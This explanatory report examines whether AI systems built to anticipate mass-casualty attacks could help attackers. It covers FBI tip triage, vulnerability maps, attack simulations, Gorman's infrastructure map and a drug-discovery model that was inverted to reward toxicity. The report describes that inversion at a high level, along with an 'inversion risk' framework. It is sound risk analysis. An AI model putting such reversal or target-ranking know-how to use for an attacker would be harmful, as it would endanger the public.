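# Dual-Use Risks of AI Systems Built to Anticipate Mass-Casualty Attacks

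## What threat-anticipation systems do and who uses them

A threat-anticipation system is software that estimates who might carry out an attack, or where, when or how they might do it, so that defenders can act first. Some of these systems sort tips from the public. Others forecast terrorism by region, rank the parts of a power or transport network by the harm their loss would cause, or simulate an attacker's choices. Police, intelligence and homeland security agencies already use some of these systems and are considering more. This report is mainly concerned with mass-casualty attacks, which are meant to kill or injure many people at once. Software that helps defenders think like an attacker might also help someone plan such an attack.

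### The argument from imagination

The case for such software usually starts with September 11, 2001. When the national commission that investigated the attacks reported in July 2004, its chairman, Thomas Kean, blamed "above all, a failure of imagination", according to the Los Angeles Times' *9/11 Report Assails Failures*. The commission meant something fairly specific by this. In the decades after Pearl Harbor, American intelligence had developed a routine for avoiding surprise: think through how an enemy might strike, list the signs that would precede the most dangerous attacks, collect intelligence on those signs, and put defenses in place. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, the 9/11 Commission report's chapter on these failures, found little evidence that anyone had regularly applied this routine to al-Qaeda, except for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The CIA's Counterterrorist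 Center had not analyzed the use of aircraft as weapons from the enemy's side, a method known as "red team" analysis. The commissioners wanted a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination".

The same chapter complicates the slogan by showing that people inside the government had imagined something close to what happened. In August 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a suicide hijacking among their scenarios and judged it unlikely. Military planners considered a similar exercise but dropped it as too unrealistic. Nobody tested the scenario or turned it into a precaution. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, testified that one more such warning would have been hard to spot among tens of thousands of others, and probably hundreds of thousands. Brookings' *The 9/11 Commission Report*, testimony to a congressional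 committee on the report, adds that good intelligence work takes judgment as well as creativity.

Mark Bailey, who chairs the department for AI, cyber, influence and data science at the National Intelligence University, applied the argument to AI in a 2025 HSToday essay, *A 9/11 Retrospective*. Giving his personal view, he proposed using large language models as "red team" scenario generators. An agency would give a model intelligence reports, intercepted communications and past cases, and the model would write unconventional attack scenarios for analysts who might otherwise dismiss them as implausible. The CIA's Red Cell, a unit for unconventional analysis, is a human precedent. The Cipher Brief's *Navigating a More Uncertain World* (2026) places the unit's first months in the immediate aftermath of the September 11 attacks.

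Bailey warned about false positives, mainly from programs that flag unusual behavior, which could overwhelm analysts with innocent cases. The warning applies to scenario writing too. If Clarke was right about the volume of warnings, a model that generates a thousand plausible scenarios in a morning gives analysts more to sort through without helping them sort it. The essay also discusses biased data, misidentified travelers, opaque decisions and the growth of surveillance, but not who else might read the scenarios.

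### Five kinds of system

The systems that agencies use or are considering have little in common technically, and they differ a good deal in how they could help someone planning an attack.

| Kind of system | Input | Output | Who sees it | What an attacker could want from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tip triage | Calls, emails and posts from the public | A score and a place in a queue | Intake staff, then investigators | To learn whether anyone has reported them |
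| Scoring of persons | Records of a person's history, travel or conduct | A risk score or a flag | Police, border and prison officers | To learn who has drawn attention |
| Forecasting by place and time | Past attacks, news, political and population data | A probability for each area and period | Analysts and planners | To learn where defenders expect little |
| Vulnerability map | The layout of sites and networks, their protection, the cost of losing them | A ranking of sites or network links | Infrastructure owners and protection planners | Help in choosing a target |
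| Attack simulation | Assumptions about an attacker's aims and means; for language models, also reports and case histories | Likely choices and their effects, or written scenarios | Red teams, exercise planners, analysts | Ideas, and a view of what defenders have prepared for |

Tip triage and the scoring of persons focus on people. A plotter who could see inside either system would learn something about their own risk of detection, which might help them avoid arrest, but almost nothing about what to attack or how. Forecasts by place and time concern attacks, but only in broad terms. A typical forecast gives the probability that some attack will occur in a district or country over a week, month or year, without identifying a specific building.

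Most of the worry about threat-anticipation systems applies to vulnerability maps and attack simulations, whose output concerns the attack itself. A vulnerability map shows both how much harm the loss of a site would cause and how poorly the site is protected, which an attacker would otherwise have to work out separately. An attack simulation adds a prediction of what an attacker with given aims and means would probably do, and how that would change if the defender moved guards or money elsewhere.

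The categories overlap more than a table can show. A single language model can summarize a tip, compare it with old case files and write an exercise scenario. For a general-purpose tool like this, the data an agency connects and the tasks it permits matter more than the software's name.

### What agencies say they use

The FBI's tip triage has one of the longest public records. Jacqueline Maguire, then the bureau's chief AI officer, said in October 2024 that its National Threat Operations Center in West Virginia receives four to five thousand calls and emails a day, MeriTalk reported. The Department of Justice described the triage method in its 2023 inventory of AI uses. A language-processing model reads the synopsis of a call, or the text of an electronic tip, and estimates the probability that it has "lead value", for instance because it contains a threat to life or merits referral to a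 partner agency. The model, which went into service in September 2019, learned from the past decisions of the staff who review complaints.

Maguire said that a human still assesses every tip, so the score affects only the order of review. Social media posts are a partial exception. The bureau receives so many that only those scoring above a set threshold go forward for review, according to the Department of Justice inventory. In a September 2019 internal email that reporters obtained for FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips*, a bureau IT specialist pointed to two tips that the new workflow would have closed and warned colleagues not to expect the algorithm to catch everything.

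The bureau has since added to the tool. *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (Washington Examiner, 2026) summarizes an op-ed in which the FBI's director, Kash Patel, describes software that transcribes each call, drafts a summary of the threat, searches the bureau's database for related complaints and assigns the lead a value. In a podcast interview covered in *Kash Patel credits AI with stopping attacks* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Patel said that AI triage of a tip had stopped a school massacre in North Carolina, and that a tip from technology companies working with the bureau had stopped a school shooting in New York.

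These are the bureau's own claims, and in both cases a tip came first. If the account is right, the software helped staff reach a warning in time, which is valuable, but it did not predict an attack that nobody had reported. Patel's further claim that the FBI had never used AI before the present leadership arrived is wrong, since the government's own 2023 inventory lists five FBI entries, including the tip scorer. Patel also told the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2026 that the bureau had stopped 1,100 people from committing terrorist attacks over 18 months. According to IANS's *FBI stopped 1,100 potential attackers* (2026), he spoke of wider AI use at the same hearing but did not attribute the 1,100 to it.

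For the rest of the federal government, the main public record is the list of AI uses that each civilian agency must publish every year. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent rebuild of the official file, counts 3,611 entries from 41 agencies in the combined list for 2025, with 285 under law enforcement. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reported 238 uses. Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) found that 86 of them are for law enforcement, including tip processing and social media analysis. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that the tip-processing tool at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a branch of DHS, runs on commercial language models that were not trained on the agency's data.

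The inventories also contain several systems that score people. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* lists Justice Department programs that predict misconduct by newly admitted prisoners, estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend, and search travel data for "atypical" air journeys. ICE had a tool that rated noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. The agency first deployed it in 2019 and has since retired it, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). These programs resemble attack prediction in that each takes a record and returns a risk, but none of them predicts attacks, and the outcomes they estimate are far more common than terrorism.

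It is hard to judge from outside how much the inventories leave out. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* explains that they exclude the Defense Department and the intelligence community and generally exempt basic and applied research. The Department of Justice acknowledges on its *AI Inventory* page, which covers the 2024 list, that it held back some information as too sensitive for law enforcement reasons. The lists also go out of date quickly. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that the FBI published 50 uses in January 2026, and that by August its chief AI officer was speaking of 139 approved ones. An agency would have good grounds to withhold a vulnerability map built on confidential data or a simulation of attacks on a real site from a public list, so the absence of such an entry would prove very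 little.

Research is easier to see because universities publish it. DHS began funding academic centers of excellence in 2004. One, at the University of Southern California, studies the risks and economics of terrorism. Another, at the University of Maryland, compiled the Global Terrorism Database, a record of past attacks that many forecasting studies rely on. Researchers in Southern California also built working software based on security games, which are mathematical models in which a defender spreads limited protection across targets and an attacker who knows the defender's policy picks the best one to attack. Airport police in Los Angeles began using such a program in 2007 to randomize their checkpoints and patrols.

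### Planning uplift and inversion risk

Whether any of these systems could help an attacker depends on a comparison. Planning uplift is how much better an attacker plans with a tool than with the best alternative already available. If Q stands for the quality of the plan, on whatever scale an evaluator chooses, then:

planning uplift = Q(with the tool) − Q(with the best alternative)

The risk from a stolen ranking depends as much on what the thief could learn elsewhere as on the ranking itself. If an agency ranks 500 sites and the ranking turns out to follow size, which anyone could look up in a public directory, a thief would gain nothing from it, even if the agency considered it secret. Stealing a ranking that draws on confidential inspection reports could help the thief a great deal.

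Uplift also varies by attacker. A tool might help a lone beginner but not a well-funded group with its own specialists, because the group has better alternatives. Uplift can even be negative, since a wrong forecast that looks authoritative could lead an attacker to a worse plan than guesswork would.

Inversion risk is the chance that a system built to anticipate attacks helps an attacker plan one. The literature has no settled name for this risk, and two related terms are broader. "Dual use" covers any technology with both peaceful and harmful applications, and "information hazard", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, covers any harm that might come from spreading true information. Inversion risk is unrelated to "model inversion", a privacy attack that recovers a model's training data.

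Two things have to happen for the risk to become real, and it helps to write them separately:

inversion risk = P(an attacker obtains the system or its substance) × P(uplift is above zero, given that they obtain it)

Attackers may be almost certain to obtain a published forecast but gain almost nothing from it, while a detailed vulnerability map in a locked room may be very hard to obtain but very useful to them. Defenders cannot easily reduce both the chance that attackers obtain a system's output and how much it would help them, because the features that make the system useful to defenders tend to increase both. Detail makes the output more valuable to anyone who holds it, and distributing it widely to the people who guard the sites gives more people the chance to lose it.

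### Three routes to an attacker

People can benefit most fully from a system by using it directly. An employee, a contractor, someone at a partner agency or an outsider with a stolen login might gain access and enter their own queries. Direct access to an attack simulation is much more useful than a report because the user can change the assumptions and run it again, but access adds little if the system only produces a fixed ranking. Intruders also risk leaving evidence for investigators if the system keeps records of its users.

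Output can also leak without the attacker gaining access to the system, when someone carelessly or deliberately passes a map, slide or written scenario to a person who should not have it. The leaked material answers the defender's question, which may not be the attacker's, and it goes out of date as sites change and guards move. But it takes no skill to read, and it cannot be recalled once it is out. Governments have lost sensitive material this way more than once.

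The remaining route is to rebuild the system, or a rough version of it, from public data and published methods, which someone with the right training can do without a breach. Controls on the original neither prevent nor detect this. The copy lacks any confidential material that went into the original, and how much is missing varies by type of system.

An outsider could not reproduce the FBI's tip scorer, which was trained on years of decisions by the bureau's own reviewers, and would have little reason to try. Forecasts by place and time are far easier to reproduce, since much of the data is open and the methods are published in journals. Vulnerability maps fall in between, because the layout of a good deal of infrastructure is public but the state of its protection often is not. For scenario writing, the underlying language model may be a commercial product that anyone can buy, as it is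 in ICE's tip processing. If an agency adopted Bailey's proposal with such a model, it would have intelligence reports that a public buyer would lack and, perhaps, permission to ask questions that are blocked in the public version.

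## The case that these systems could help attackers

Well before language models existed, security officials worried that maps of weak points could help attackers. People who study drug design, biology and commercial chatbots have since added to the argument, which in its strongest form consists of four claims.

1. Defenders and attackers ask the same question. A graduate student who mapped American infrastructure phrased it as "If I were Osama bin Laden, where would I want to attack?", Blumenfeld (2003) reported in the Washington Post.
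2. Public facts that are harmless one by one can become sensitive when somebody combines them. Dave McCurdy, a former chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said in Fox News' *Student Demonstrates That Some Information Is Too Much* that such facts "may not mean much" separately, but that merging them might produce "something that has great impact".
3. A model trained to avoid harm can be turned to seek it. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer drug design, describes the methods that generate new molecules as "indifferent to the sign of the objective they optimise".
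4. Software can stand in for expertise that an attacker lacks. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, compared pairs of past attacks in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* in September 2026. Brobst put the difference in deaths largely down to "knowledge, planning, and logistics, all things which AI can assist with".

Part of the case relies on analogy, because only the student was describing a tool for finding weak points. McCurdy was talking about information on the web, the review is about medicines, and Brobst was writing about commercial AI models.

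Three of the claims, if true, together imply that a threat-anticipation system could give an attacker a good plan: defenders and attackers are trying to answer the same question, combining public facts yields something new, and a model built for protection can be used for attack. Planning uplift also requires that the plan be better than one the attacker could have made without the system. The claim about expertise supports this for unskilled attackers.

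### The Gorman map

The student was Sean Gorman, who was studying for a doctorate in public policy at George Mason University in Virginia. He had come to the subject through economics. In his master's thesis, he studied where the Internet's physical infrastructure was and whether its location affected growth, and he had planned to extend the work to other countries, according to *On the Map*, a university profile by Rappaport. The September 11 attacks came a month after he arrived on campus, and his research turned to security.

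Gorman worked with two colleagues, Laurie Schintler and Rajendra Kulkarni, to map every business and industrial sector in the American economy. He then overlaid the fiber-optic network that connects them and used mathematical formulas to look for critical links. He found all his material on the public Internet, and none of it was classified.

A map like this can reveal something that its sources do not. Suppose a company buys communications service from two providers so that it stays connected if one fails. Each provider's map shows a sound route, and only someone who overlays the two maps will see that both routes run through the same cable. Gorman and Schintler demonstrated something similar to chief information officers from large financial firms. When they clicked on a single cable running into an office, the names of 25 telecommunications providers came up, and the executives suggested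 that the researchers not leave the building with the laptop.

Government officials reacted similarly. Richard Clarke, who had recently been the White House's cyberterrorism chief, said that Gorman should hand the thesis to his professor and get his grade, "and then they both should burn it". Brenton Greene, who directed infrastructure coordination at DHS, called the project "a cookbook of how to exploit the vulnerabilities of our nation's infrastructure". Greene still applauded the work, as long as Gorman did not publish the details. He was also trying to help the researchers' center get federal money.

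Officials who wanted to classify the thesis had no power to do so. Steven Aftergood, who ran the Federation of American Scientists' project on government secrecy, told WNYC that classification covers only the government's own information, with an exception for nuclear weapons. The university, which hoped to work with DHS, restricted the work instead. It put the team in a locked lab with a shredder and limited Gorman to publishing only the most general parts of the work. When a computer failed, the researchers froze and smashed its hard drive and ran magnets over it. The university also insisted that The Washington Post not print his results, and the newspaper agreed.

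Aftergood doubted that the map added much to the danger. He said an attacker would not need a dissertation to find a weakness, because "there are vulnerabilities all around us". But he would accept suppressing detailed information on making biological weapons, and he presumed that Gorman was right to keep the map in secure storage. Others thought the alarm was selective. In *Student dissertation or company press releases*, posted to a mailing list for network operators, Donelan (2003) pointed out that while people talked of locking up a student's thesis, government contractors were issuing press releases about web portals for emergency responders.

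Aftergood is right that finding a weakness doesn't require a doctorate. But Gorman used his formulas to look for the most important links, and identifying the worst of many weaknesses is harder than finding one. Such a ranking could greatly help a group that wants to cause the largest possible disruption, though it wouldn't help an attacker who would settle for any unguarded crowd.

John Voeller, an infrastructure security expert at the engineering firm Black and Veatch, told Fox News that "the big, obvious targets are not the most interesting" to terrorists, because their goal is to terrify and there are easier ways to do it. This is a fair objection to the claim that attackers and defenders ask the same question. Both may ask where an attack would do the most harm, but a defender may measure harm in lost output and an attacker in deaths or headlines. Gorman's project concerned economic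 damage, so it is an imperfect precedent for mass-casualty attacks. It supports the claim about combining facts much better, because people who ran parts of these systems were surprised by what they saw.

Some people told Blumenfeld that the whole thing should be published, because naming the critical targets would force government and industry to protect them. Michael Vatis, the first director of the federal National Infrastructure Protection Center, had some sympathy with this and did not think "security through obscurity is a winning strategy". But he also pointed to the dangerous gap between exposing a weakness and fixing it. Software companies can sometimes fix a weakness in days, but rerouting cables or rebuilding a substation takes far longer, so the argument for publishing is weaker for physical infrastructure than for code.

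The financial executives' response suggests a middle course. After the closed demonstration, they decided to hold an exercise with the telecommunications industry that would simulate a combined cyberattack and bombing and measure the effect on financial services. They made this decision without anyone publishing the map. But an exercise doesn't fix the weaknesses it reveals, and firms had reasons to keep quiet about what they learned, including worries about customers, liability and competitors. Publicity would have made it harder for them to delay repairs.

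Gorman eventually compromised with DHS by publishing the dissertation and putting the more sensitive material in a separate report. In 2006 he and two professors founded a mapping company, FortiusOne, and DHS became one of its main clients. He later told Rappaport that some people wanted to obscure all data that revealed vulnerabilities, while others wanted to fix the vulnerabilities. Because the details stayed private, neither Clarke's fear nor the case for publicity was really tested. Private reports can also leak, as happened later when the press obtained findings from a federal study of the power grid.

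### A drug-discovery model in reverse

The best-known demonstration that a protective model can be repurposed to cause harm comes from chemistry. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses AI to look for new medicines. The organizers of an arms control conference in Switzerland invited it to speak about how people might misuse such software. "The thought had never previously struck us", the company's researchers and their co-authors wrote, as quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

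Software of this kind proposes molecules, scores them and searches for better ones. In a much simplified form, the score is:

score = predicted benefit − w × predicted harm

Here w is a positive number that sets how heavily the search penalizes harm. If someone makes w negative, the same search rewards harm. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues tested a similar change in software that had penalized toxicity, making it reward toxicity instead. Within hours it generated 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons and new structures that the model predicted would be even more toxic.

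The researchers made none of the molecules and decided against even narrowing the list by computer, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, so the toxicity remained a prediction. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes the test as showing how easily someone could redirect the search and how much it would then produce, but leaving open how poisonous the new structures were.

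Specialists disagreed about how worried to be. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefense at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past weapons programs, what looked possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. She thought regulation might be premature until someone showed that the technology could readily help make a weapon. Elana Fertig, a computational cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thought speed still mattered, because generating many hazardous candidates quickly could shorten the work. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) argued more bluntly that it is unreasonable to worry about AI inventing chemical weapons when the world already has enough of them. On this view, a new poison provides little uplift to an attacker who could already choose from plenty of old ones.

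Urbina and colleagues proposed keeping such models behind an interface that limits what users can do, screening people who ask for sensitive code or data, and setting up a hotline for reporting misuse. They also briefed the White House's science office. More recently, *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (2026) examines withholding data as a remedy for the "dual use risks of predictive chemistry." *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) makes a parallel point about biology, where a model that helps design treatments for a virus could also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

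The result applies to some threat-anticipation systems better than others. A tip scorer has no measure of harm to reverse. A vulnerability map doesn't need reversing because it already ranks the most harmful losses first. Neither does a security game, because the defender's calculation already includes the attacker's best choice. A language model writes attack scenarios on request, so the instructions it accepts matter more than the sign of any term in a formula. A reversed search is also only as good as its predictions. Chemists can train a toxicity model on measurements of many compounds, but mass-casualty attacks are rare and differ greatly from one another.

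### Officials and researchers since 2025

Some of those who voice this concern run or advise security services. Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in an October 2025 speech, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025), that people planning terrorism were already trying to use AI for "target reconnaissance", propaganda and weapons research. He gave no example and did not say whether the attempts had worked. He also said MI5 itself uses AI to find a gun among thousands of images or a buried phrase that reveals an assassination plot.

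Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, listed "attack facilitation" among seven risks from generative AI in a 2025 report. This risk includes research into "key events and locations for targeting purposes", in a passage quoted by LADbible. A vulnerability map gives defenders similar information. But Hall was cautious about the size of the threat, which remained "purely theoretical" without more evidence of use in practice, according to Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’*.

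Amy McAuliffe, a former CIA executive, is more concerned that adversaries will gain access to the information defenders have gathered. After September 11, investigators blamed agencies for keeping their information apart, and AI now offers a way to pool and search it. Pooling the information also makes it a more valuable target for theft. McAuliffe said in AFCEA's *AI, Data-Sharing and Avoiding the Next ‘Failure of Imagination’* (2026) that models with strong hacking skills, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, make it easier for adversaries to access such information. She expects these models to favor attackers in the short term, but said that experts think they will help defenders more in the long run. Her examples mainly concern China and other states. A government that steals a vulnerability map could use it for purposes other than mass killing, though it could also pass the map to a group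 that wants to carry out a mass-casualty attack.

### The weakest claim

The claim about expertise has the least evidence behind it, though it fits a common view of terrorism. Broekaret and Clarke write that analysts have traditionally treated new technology as a "force multiplier" for extremists, but they question how far that holds for the Islamic State and AI. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to lower barriers to planning, among other things, but not to transform terrorism overnight.

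Hall's description of attackers' use of AI as "purely theoretical" now looks out of date. Brobst reports in Breaking Defense that the Islamic State has circulated a guide to AI tools among its supporters, and that a study of Boko Haram in Nigeria found the group using AI to plan attacks, but neither finding shows that AI improved the plans. Brobst also compares the 2015 shooting in San Bernardino, which killed 14 people, with the Paris attacks of the same year, which killed 130. Planning was part of the difference, but a married couple carried out the first and an organized network the second, and a chatbot cannot supply more attackers. Few experiments have tested directly whether AI improves attack plans. A footnote in Hall's report, published by the UK government, cites a 2023 RAND experiment on biological attacks, in which plans made with language models were not significantly more feasible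 than plans made without them. Models have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence of what current ones could do.

Even if Brobst is right about commercial AI, the claim supports the case against threat-anticipation systems less than it seems to, because Brobst's examples involve tools the public can already use. The more expertise those tools supply, the less an attacker would gain from stealing a defender's system, apart from its confidential data and looser restrictions.

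## The case that attackers would gain little and secrecy would cost defenders more

Some terrorism researchers think these fears are based on a mistaken view of attackers. They argue that most groups do not want new methods and most plots do not fail for lack of a good plan, so help with planning would usually make little difference. Secrecy, however, definitely harms defenders, because the people who could fix a weakness may never hear about it.

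### Why groups stick to familiar methods

Daniel Byman of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Subrahmanian point out that a botched operation can expose a terrorist group's network, deprive the group of a safe haven, alienate its supporters and provoke retaliation. Experiments are also risky, because each trial gives informers and surveillance another chance to detect the group. A shooting or a conventional bombing already brings the fear and publicity that the group wants. Byman and Subrahmanian report that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

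Groups do adopt new tools, but usually ones that anyone can buy. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, cite Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that extremists favor technology that is cheap, simple, easy to conceal and commercially available. A security agency's threat-anticipation system is none of these things to an outsider. A group that wanted help from software would find it easier to use a commercial chatbot, which some plotters have already done.

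The 80 percent figure counts attacks rather than deaths, so it describes ordinary terrorism better than mass-casualty attacks. It also concerns weapons, and a group that would never risk an unfamiliar weapon might still welcome advice on where to use a familiar one, which a vulnerability map could give. The September 11 hijackers combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide attack, in a way that nobody had before. Established groups' conservatism is therefore a good reason to doubt that they would act on a simulation full of exotic scenarios, but a weaker reason to dismiss the risk of a leaked map, which they could use without changing their methods.

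### What stops most plots

Byman and Subrahmanian write that many attacks collapse because of stress, inexperience, poor tradecraft or bad logistics, and that AI cannot remove these problems. Written instructions are of limited help because they convey what Broekaert and Clarke call explicit knowledge, not the tacit knowledge that people acquire by practice. The Islamic State had years of experience with vehicle bombs, but toward the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017 its bombs became less reliable and less deadly, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had been killed and much of the group's knowledge was lost with them.

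A simple model shows what this implies for the choice of target. Suppose a plotter must get materials, have enough skill, keep their nerve and avoid detection, and that these are independent of one another. Then:

expected deaths = P(materials) × P(skill) × P(nerve) × P(no detection) × deaths if the attack succeeds

If a plot has four steps and the chance of success at each is one half, only one plot in 16 succeeds. Choosing a target where a successful attack would kill 20 people instead of 10 raises the expected deaths per plot from about 0.6 to about 1.25. Skeptics can fairly call that increase small, and it would be smaller if the steps were harder, but the choice of target would double the expected deaths however hard the steps were.

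The steps also depend on the target. A plotter who used a vulnerability map to pick a poorly protected site might need less skill and run less risk of being caught. The skeptics' argument is strong for plotters who would fail anywhere, but weak for a competent group that already has its people and materials and is choosing a target.

Breaking into a security agency's network to get a defender's system would also attract the attention a plotter wants to avoid. Broekaert and Clarke describe a trade-off from Jacob Shapiro's book *The Terrorist's Dilemma*, in which plotters who spend time staying hidden have less time to plan, while the communication that good planning requires gives investigators more to find. The risk of detection protects defenders much less if an employee leaks the system's output or somebody posts it online by mistake.

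### Cheaper expertise and rare attackers

Groups may have avoided difficult methods because experts were scarce and risky to recruit. If so, AI could make them less conservative by supplying some of the expertise. Byman and Subrahmanian think AI lets less-trained people do work that used to require experts, but they still expect only "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors", because software does not provide trust, money or experience in the field. Broekaert and Clarke also expect moderate effects in the more likely scenarios, though they warn that small gains in efficiency can add up.

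Analysts have misjudged terrorists' use of technology before. Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, whom Broekaert and Clarke quote, admitted that he had dismissed early worries about terrorists using drones. Analysts had imagined terrorists trying to copy large American military drones, which American airpower would easily shoot down. The Islamic State adapted small ones instead. Experts failed to anticipate this, even though choosing a cheap, available product fits well with the theory that terrorist groups are conservative.

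The more serious objection is that most mass-casualty risk may come from attackers who are nothing like the typical terrorist group. Even very violent organizations usually have supporters they don't want to kill or repel. Cults and people who hate society don't have this restraint, and Byman and Subrahmanian consider them the bigger biological weapons threat. "Small probabilities combined with catastrophic consequences justify sustained vigilance," they write. A few such attackers could account for much of the expected harm while hardly affecting the statistics on how terrorists usually behave.

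The standard example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with many scientists and engineers. Its biological program failed to produce a successful attack, which skeptics take as evidence of how hard such weapons are to use. But the cult did release a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Because Aum had its own experts, it would probably have gained less from software's advice than an isolated, unskilled person would, though that person would struggle most to carry the advice out. The attacker to worry about is somewhere in between, with enough skill to act on good advice but not enough to work out a plan alone, and nobody knows how many such people there are.

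### The milk paper

A dispute in 2005 publicly tested the argument that secrecy harms defenders. Lawrence Wein, a business professor at Stanford University, and Yifan Liu, a graduate student, had simulated a deliberate poisoning of the American milk supply, without using AI. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish their paper in late May. Then the Department of Health and Human Services called it a "road map for terrorists" and asked the journal to withdraw it, the FAS Project on Government Secrecy (2005) reported. The journal delayed publication while the National Academy of Sciences, which publishes it, discussed the paper with officials. *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) reports that the paper came out at the end of June without substantive changes.

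HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism* quotes a letter from Stewart Simonson, the assistant secretary who made the request, objecting to "very detailed information on vulnerability nodes" in the supply chain. A department spokesman added that if the consequences were dire, HHS would have to deal with them, not the Academy. That complaint about who bears the risk is fair, and it helps explain why officials tend to prefer secrecy. People would blame them for an attack that followed publication, but few would notice if a weakness went unfixed because a paper stayed private.

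In an editorial, Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, defended the decision to publish. He could find nothing in the paper that would be important to a terrorist and wasn't already on the web, according to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*. In the editorial, which Reason's *Bioterrorism* quotes at length, Alberts also argued that publication would make the country safer because other scientists could criticize and improve the analysis, and because ideas for better defenses often come from unexpected people. He added that if only government contractors did such work, in secret, many of the people who needed a warning would not get one, and the federal government might itself badly misjudge the danger.

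If the paper contained nothing new for an attacker, what did it offer defenders? The best answer is that attackers and defenders need different information. Someone deciding whether to pay for a safeguard wants to know how bad an attack could be and how much the safeguard would reduce the harm, and the model provided estimates that the scattered public facts did not. An attacker has less use for the value of a safeguard, but an estimate of how bad an attack could be might still influence their choice of target.

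Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association, an industry group, raised a different objection to the claim that there was nothing new. In the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*, he argued that people should think about copycats and disturbed individuals as well as organized terrorists. Unlike Alberts, who had considered what a person could find by looking, Detlefsen worried about people who would never have thought to look. The story had by then appeared in more than 500 newspapers, though much of that attention came from the fight over publication and is hard to blame on the paper alone. Detlefsen also feared that consumers would stop buying milk for no good reason, a real cost but one that falls largely on the industry he represented.

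Other critics thought the paper was wrong rather than dangerous. The FAS Project on Government Secrecy noted that some scientists who reviewed it wanted a rebuttal instead of censorship because they considered its assumptions alarmist. Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist at the University of Maryland, disputed how easily terrorists could obtain and use the poison, and complained of "gross exaggeration surrounding the potential for bioterrorism."

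Secrecy had contributed to the disagreement. Detlefsen said that government research contradicted one of Wein's main assumptions, but acknowledged that the studies were not public. Wein had relied on published work about other foods. Alberts learned only in the meetings with officials that the industry had improved its processing since 2001, so the country might be safer than the paper estimated. Outsiders had produced a worse estimate because they could not see the best evidence, which is close to what the editorial warned about. An AI system built on public data could make the same kind of mistake, and the people able to correct it might not be free to do so.

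The dairy industry's best argument was that owners can learn about a weakness without the public learning about it. According to Detlefsen in the National Academies volume, the Food and Drug Administration had raised this scenario with the industry in 2002, and farms and plants had since tightened their security. Owners can't repair a weakness they haven't heard about, but if Detlefsen is right, telling them doesn't require publication. Sean Gorman's private briefings on the map of American infrastructure worked on the same principle.

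Private warnings are enough only if owners act on them, so the case for publicity is strongest where owners already know about a problem and nobody can make them fix it. Wein had briefed officials and the dairy industry in the fall of 2004, months before the dispute, and still saw "no perceptible move" in the food industry or government toward guarding against deliberate attack, as Check reported. The industry said it had done a great deal, but that was its own account. Wein thought publicity could help the public press slow policymakers to act. Alberts argued that because many of the protective guidelines were voluntary, federal officials needed help from the states and the public to get everyone to follow them.

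Well-intentioned secrecy can also backfire. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* describes researchers who reported a new form of a toxin in 2013 but withheld its genetic sequence to prevent misuse. That decision may have increased the risk, because existing antitoxins reportedly did not work against the new form, and other laboratories cannot easily check such a finding or develop a defense without the underlying data.

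The argument for openness is much weaker for a vulnerability map than for a scientific model. Scientists anywhere might improve a method for estimating harm, but very few people can repair a particular site, and they do not need a ranking of other sites to do it. An agency could publish its method and tell each site's owner only about that site's weaknesses. This would preserve most of the benefits Alberts described, although outsiders could not check the ranking itself.

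### Alarm as a distraction

Concern about exotic threats diverts officials' attention from more likely ones. *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (Lawson, 2026) applies this argument to AI. Sean Lawson, who has written a book on "cyber-doom" rhetoric, blames the failure to foresee September 11 on "over active imaginations". He recalls that security officials in the 1990s were preoccupied with cyberterrorism and with chemical and biological weapons, and says they imagined so many new technological threats that they didn't know which to concentrate on.

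Lawson thinks officials are now repeating the mistake. He criticizes the House Intelligence Committee's August 2026 review of the 9/11 Commission's report, which recommended addressing "Black Swan" risks (rare and extreme surprises) from AI. He also criticizes Philip Bobbitt, a National Security Council official under President Clinton, who warned in the New York Times of cyberattacks designed by AI and of small groups using it to make a deadly pathogen. But the committee looked beyond exotic dangers and also wanted a review of classification rules, because excessive secrecy can stop agencies from sharing useful information, according to IANS's *US panel flags emerging terrorism threats* (2026).

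The 9/11 Commission's findings give Lawson some support, since unconventional weapons were the one al-Qaeda threat the government had regularly thought through. But telling officials to concentrate on likely threats would not have helped, because those who considered a suicide hijacking dismissed it as unlikely or unrealistic.

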